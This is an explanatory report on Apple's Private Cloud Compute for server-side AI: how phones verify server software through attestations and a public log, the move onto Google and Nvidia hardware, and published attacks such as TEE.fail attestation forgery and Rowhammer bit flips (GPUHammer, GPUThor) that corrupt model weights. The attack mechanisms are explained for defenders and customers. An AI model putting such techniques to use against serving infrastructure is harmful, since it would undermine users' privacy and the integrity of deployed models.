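The check matters because a server running a language model has to read a request to answer it. Apple's iMessage servers, by contrast, can't read messages whatever software they run, because only the sender's and recipient's devices can decrypt them. Methods exist for computing on encrypted data, but the security company Trail of Bits noted in *PCC* (2024) that they don't yet scale to large language models. Apple therefore tries to ensure that only the software answering a request can read it, and that outsiders can find out what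 that software does.

### One request from phone to server

Suppose somebody asks an iPhone to compare the terms in several long emails, and the phone's own model can't manage it. The request then goes through these steps:

1. The phone writes the request, which contains the prompt, the model it needs and a few settings.
2. It asks Apple's load balancer, the machine that distributes the work, for suitable servers. It sends a single-use credential to show that the request is legitimate, but nothing that identifies the user. A relay run by another company hides the phone's network address.
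3. The load balancer returns a small selection of servers that are probably free.
4. The phone compares each server's attestation with the public log of releases and rejects any server that doesn't match.
5. The phone encrypts the request so that only the remaining servers can read it.
6. One of them decrypts the request, runs the model, returns the answer and deletes the data.

The attestation in step 4 contains measurements, which are hashes of the server's software. If Apple added one line to the operating system to save users' requests, the hash would change, and phones would reject the server until Apple entered the new version in the log. The phone encrypts the request to a key that stays inside the attested server's Secure Enclave, a separate security processor. An impostor that copied a genuine server's attestation still couldn't read the request.

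The small selection in step 3 limits the damage if somebody breaks into one server. Suppose Apple had 10,000 servers and each phone encrypted its request to ten of them. A single compromised server could then read about one request in 1,000. The attacker couldn't steer a particular politician's requests to that server, because the load balancer has no information about who sent them.

### A server without an administrator's login

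The servers use secure boot, as iPhones do. They can run only code on a list that Apple has signed and approved for that particular server. The Secure Enclave loads the list, and nobody can add to it while the server is running. Apple protects the model files with the same kind of seal as the operating system, so altering the stored weights would break the seal.

Administrators usually repair servers through a remote shell, which lets them type commands from another computer. Anyone with that access could read users' requests or load different software. Apple left the shell out of these servers, along with debugging tools and general-purpose logging. Only predefined records, such as performance figures, can leave the server. The server also generates new random keys for its data storage each time it restarts and doesn't keep the old ones, so anything left on the disk becomes unreadable.

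Apple takes high-resolution images of each server's components at the factory, then seals the server and activates a tamper switch. Staff check the hardware again at the data centre while an outside observer watches. The server gets the certificate that phones require only after this check. Apple accepts that a skilled attacker with physical access might still defeat some of the hardware's protections, but it aims to make doing so on a large scale very expensive and likely to be noticed. Outsiders can confirm from the published software that there is no shell, but they mostly have to trust Apple about what happens in the factory.

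Deleting every request also makes misuse harder to spot. OpenAI can cut off an organisation that repeatedly sends high-risk requests because it can connect those requests to an account. Apple designed its system to prevent that connection. Apple could filter each request inside the server, but it couldn't search a month of one person's requests for a suspicious pattern.

### What researchers can inspect

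Apple records the measurements of every release in an append-only log, so nobody can remove or change an entry without leaving evidence. Such logs usually arrange the hashes in a tree, where each hash summarises the two below it. A phone then needs only about log₂ n hashes to confirm that a release is in a log with n entries, or about 20 for a million entries.

Apple also promises to publish the software, including the operating system and the programs that start the server. Researchers can check that its hash matches the log and then study what it does. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes a free research environment where they can run a release on a Mac with at least 16 GB of memory, modify it and try demonstration models. Apple publishes the source code for some of the parts that matter most to security. According to 9to5Mac, Apple pays up to $1 million to anyone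 who finds a way to run their own code on the system remotely.

Apple has up to 90 days to publish a release after entering it in the log, so a phone may send private data to software that no outsider has examined yet. If Apple added something improper, researchers might not find it for weeks, but the log entry would make it hard for Apple to deny that the release had existed. Trail of Bits judged in 2024 that the design went beyond most other cloud AI services.

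### What an attestation proves

An attestation proves that a genuine server has loaded software with a particular hash, as long as nobody has stolen the key that signs the attestation. It does not prove that the software keeps requests private. Researchers can study the release to investigate that, but they may miss a flaw, as they do in other software.

The hash also doesn't show whether the model gives good answers, any more than a publisher's signature on a model file does. Researchers may not be able to examine the real model either, because Apple promised to publish the operating system, applications and other programs but didn't mention the models' weights.

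Customers could still check whether a closed model has changed since its audit, without anyone publishing the weights. The auditor could record a hash of the weights it tested. If the servers' attestations included a hash of the weights in use, customers could compare the two.

The same method would have exposed the gap in xAI's records in July 2025, when its published prompts lacked the instructions it blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts. If the server had measured the system prompt along with the software, its hash wouldn't have matched the public version's. Customers could then have known exactly which prompt Grok was using, but not whether it was a good one. The measurement would still exclude users' messages, search results and stored notes because they differ from one request to the next.

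### The move into Google's data centres

In 2024 Apple ran all of Private Cloud Compute on its own chips in its own data centres. Business Standard's *Apple AI now runs on Google, Nvidia tech* (2026) reports that Apple and Google announced in January 2026 that Apple's next models would be based on Google's Gemini. In June, Apple said it would also run some requests in Google's data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* explains that this is for the most demanding tasks, such as complex reasoning and using tools on the user's behalf. Apple built a model called AFM 3 Cloud Pro for Nvidia's chips, according to HotHardware's *Apple Taps NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs In Google Cloud*.

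| | Original system | System on Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the building | Apple | Google |
| Who makes the main security hardware | Apple | Intel, Nvidia and Google |
| Who approves the software | Apple | Apple |

Apple still uses the original system for other requests and says that the same privacy rules apply to both. To replace its control over the hardware, Apple keeps a public ledger of every Google machine that belongs to the service. Where a compromised component could leak users' data, Apple requires attestations that depend on at least two independent manufacturers, so stealing one company's secrets shouldn't be enough to fake an attestation.

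The new system didn't have all these protections when Apple announced it. MacRumors' *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers* (2026) reported on 8 June that Apple would add them gradually during beta testing. Apple planned to finish adding them over the summer and to publish an updated security guide later in the year. It also promised to publish all the programs for the Google version and to give researchers access to live servers through its reward scheme.

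### Hiding weights from the data centre's owner

Apple's new system relies on Nvidia's version of confidential computing, which extends a trusted execution environment from the main processor to the graphics chips that run the model. *Private Cloud Compute* is mainly about protecting users' requests, but the same technology can protect the developer's weights. With it, a company could rent computers from a rival without letting the rival's staff copy its model.

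*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains how this works. The main processor runs the developer's software inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer, and encrypts its memory with keys that the data centre's operator never gets. The graphics chip starts in a protected mode. The connections between the processor and the graphics chips, and between graphics chips, are also encrypted. The developer asks both the main processor and the graphics chip for an attestation, and can withhold the weights until both pass.

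Apple is the clearest example of a major AI developer using this technology. Nvidia says its Blackwell chips now run models for Apple that Apple and Google built together. Hiding the weights from the host is probably less important here, since the host helped build the model.

Other developers have at least shown interest in stronger protection. Security chiefs at OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to the SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues, which sets requirements for AI chips that go beyond what Blackwell offers. But contributing doesn't commit either company to using such chips.

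### Breaking the proof with equipment costing under $1,000

In October 2025, researchers showed that an attacker who could open a server might be able to forge its attestations. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes placing a device between a server's processor and memory to watch the encrypted data passing between them. Earlier researchers had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs for less than $1,000 from second-hand parts and simple tools. They also needed control of the server's operating system, which a data centre's operator normally has.

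The attack exploits the way server processors encrypt memory. In simplified form, the encrypted data C depends on a key K, the memory address a and the data d:

C = E(K, a, d)

If the processor writes the same data to the same address twice, the encrypted version is the same both times. An observer who works out what some of the encrypted values stand for can recognise them later without knowing the key. For example, if one address always contains either "yes" or "no", an observer who learns which encrypted value means "yes" can read every later answer at that address.

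Intel's older protection for personal computers also mixed in a value that changed with every write, so repeated data looked different each time. Intel dropped this in its server chips to protect up to 1 TB of memory instead of 512 MB.

Chuang and colleagues used the attack to extract an attestation key from an Intel machine with a fully up-to-date security status. The key let them falsely certify any computer as a properly protected server. They also passed off another computer's Nvidia attestation as their own and ran AI software without protection, while its users would have seen a valid check. On AMD's newest server chips, they recovered secret keys from a protected virtual machine.

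The chip makers replied that they had never promised to stop attacks of this kind. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats Intel's position on two earlier attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, which used similar devices on older machines. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no plans for a fix, because AMD also considers physical attacks out of scope.

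This is a fair account of what the companies' technical documents promise, but it leaves a serious gap for customers who bought the technology to avoid having to trust the data centre's operator, who has both the physical access and the control of the operating system that the attack requires. The technology still protects against an outside hacker or a curious employee who can reach the server only over a network.

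Intel told the researchers that updates can't change the memory encryption on current machines, so updates won't solve the problem there. *TEE Anchor* (2026) concluded that waiting for better hardware was not realistic. Chuang and colleagues suggest that customers accept attestations only from specific machines they know are in secure buildings.

Apple's ledger of Google's hardware does much the same thing. An attacker who extracted a key from a second-hand Intel server at home would have a key for a machine that isn't in the ledger. To attack a listed machine, they would need to get inside Google's data centre and defeat a second manufacturer's attestation, and they would still receive only a small, random share of requests. Apple's original system uses Apple's own chips, which Chuang and colleagues didn't attack.

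Attackers don't always need physical access, though. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that recovers a root secret behind the attestation key of AMD's older Milan server chips.

### Flipping bits in a model's memory

Another group of attacks, called Rowhammer, changes a model's weights while a graphics chip is using them. Memory chips store each bit as an electric charge in a cell. If a program reads one row of cells rapidly enough, charge can leak from the neighbouring rows and turn a 1 into a 0 or the reverse. The attacker doesn't need permission to read or write the victim's data, but has to run a program on the same graphics chip, which can happen when a cloud company shares one chip among several customers.

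*GPUHammer* (2025), from the University of Toronto, was the first to do this on Nvidia graphics chips. The researchers attacked image-recognition models running on an A6000, a workstation card. According to SecurityWeek, a single flipped bit could reduce a model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%. The models choose among 1,000 kinds of object, so random guessing would also be right about 0.1% of the time.

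One bit can do so much damage because of how computers store weights. A common 16-bit format uses one bit for the sign, five for an exponent e and ten for a fraction f:

weight = ±2^(e − 15) × (1 + f/1,024)

For a weight of 0.5, e is 14 and f is 0. In binary, 14 is 01110. Flipping the first bit gives 11110, which is 30, and the weight becomes 2^15 = 32,768. A number that large can outweigh all the others in a calculation. Flipping the last bit of the fraction only changes the weight to about 0.5005, which would probably make no difference.

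Nvidia advised customers to turn on error-correcting memory, which stores an extra byte for every 16 bytes of data. The extra byte lets the chip repair one flipped bit in each group and detect two. This uses 6.25% of the memory and can slow the chip by up to 10%, but it stopped both GPUHammer and *GPUBreach* (2026), a later attack that used flipped bits to take control of the whole computer. GPUBreach could make deliberate changes to a model instead of just ruining it, though the researchers completed the full attack on only one graphics card.

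Later in 2026 the Toronto group found a way past error correction. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) caused about 114,000 flips per gigabyte on an A6000 with error correction off, compared with 16 for GPUHammer. With so many flips, two or three sometimes fall in the same group. Three can cause the chip to "correct" the data to a wrong value without reporting an error. With error correction on, the team still gained full control of a computer containing an A6000. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports this result for four kinds of card, but the paper demonstrates it only on the A6000. The other three were in the cloud, where the researchers couldn't switch error correction on.

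The Next Web also reports that Nvidia issued a security notice on 21 August. Nvidia recommends using error correction together with a feature that restricts which parts of the computer's memory a graphics chip can access, watching for unusual numbers of errors, and limiting untrusted programs. No software patch exists, and Lin and colleagues think a full solution needs stronger protection in the memory hardware.

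They found no flips on the cards they tested with HBM, the kind of memory in Nvidia's main data-centre chips. This is encouraging for services like Apple's. It also helps that Apple's servers run only approved code, so a stranger can't rent time on one and start a Rowhammer program. But an attestation measures the software when it loads. If somebody flipped a bit in the weights later, the measurement would stay the same, and customers would believe they were using the original model.

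### Who holds the signing keys

According to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), trusted execution environments separate the company that runs a chip from the company that secures it and from whoever controls the data. Apple's system on Google Cloud separates these roles, but Apple still decides which software the servers run. Apple says its devices will trust only software that Apple has cryptographically approved.

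Apple can therefore change the model for everyone whenever it likes. It signs a release with new weights, adds it to the log and installs it, and users' phones accept it. Ordinary improvements arrive this way, and so would a change ordered by a government or arranged by a dishonest manager. Apple also writes the phone software that checks the log, so it could in principle weaken the check with an update.

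The log makes such a change harder to hide. Someone who stole only the signing key would still have to get the altered release into the log and onto the servers. If Apple made the change, it would leave a permanent record. Apple also can't direct one person's requests to a special server, so to target one user it would have to risk exposing the change to many. This is stronger protection than xAI had in May 2025, when somebody altered Grok's prompt without approval. However, if Apple replaced only the weights, the log would show that something had changed but not how the new model would behave differently.

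The chip makers hold another set of keys, used to certify the hardware. Anyone with Intel's master key could certify a fake processor as genuine without attacking a real one. This is the reason for requiring attestations from two manufacturers. If each had an independent 1% chance of losing control of its keys, the chance of both losing control would be 0.01%.

Apple could apply the same principle to its software by having phones require a second signature from an outside organisation. The second signer would need time to examine each release, which would delay urgent security fixes. It would also need access to the weights to test the model as well as the programs around it. Apple would also have to give up sole control over what its servers run.
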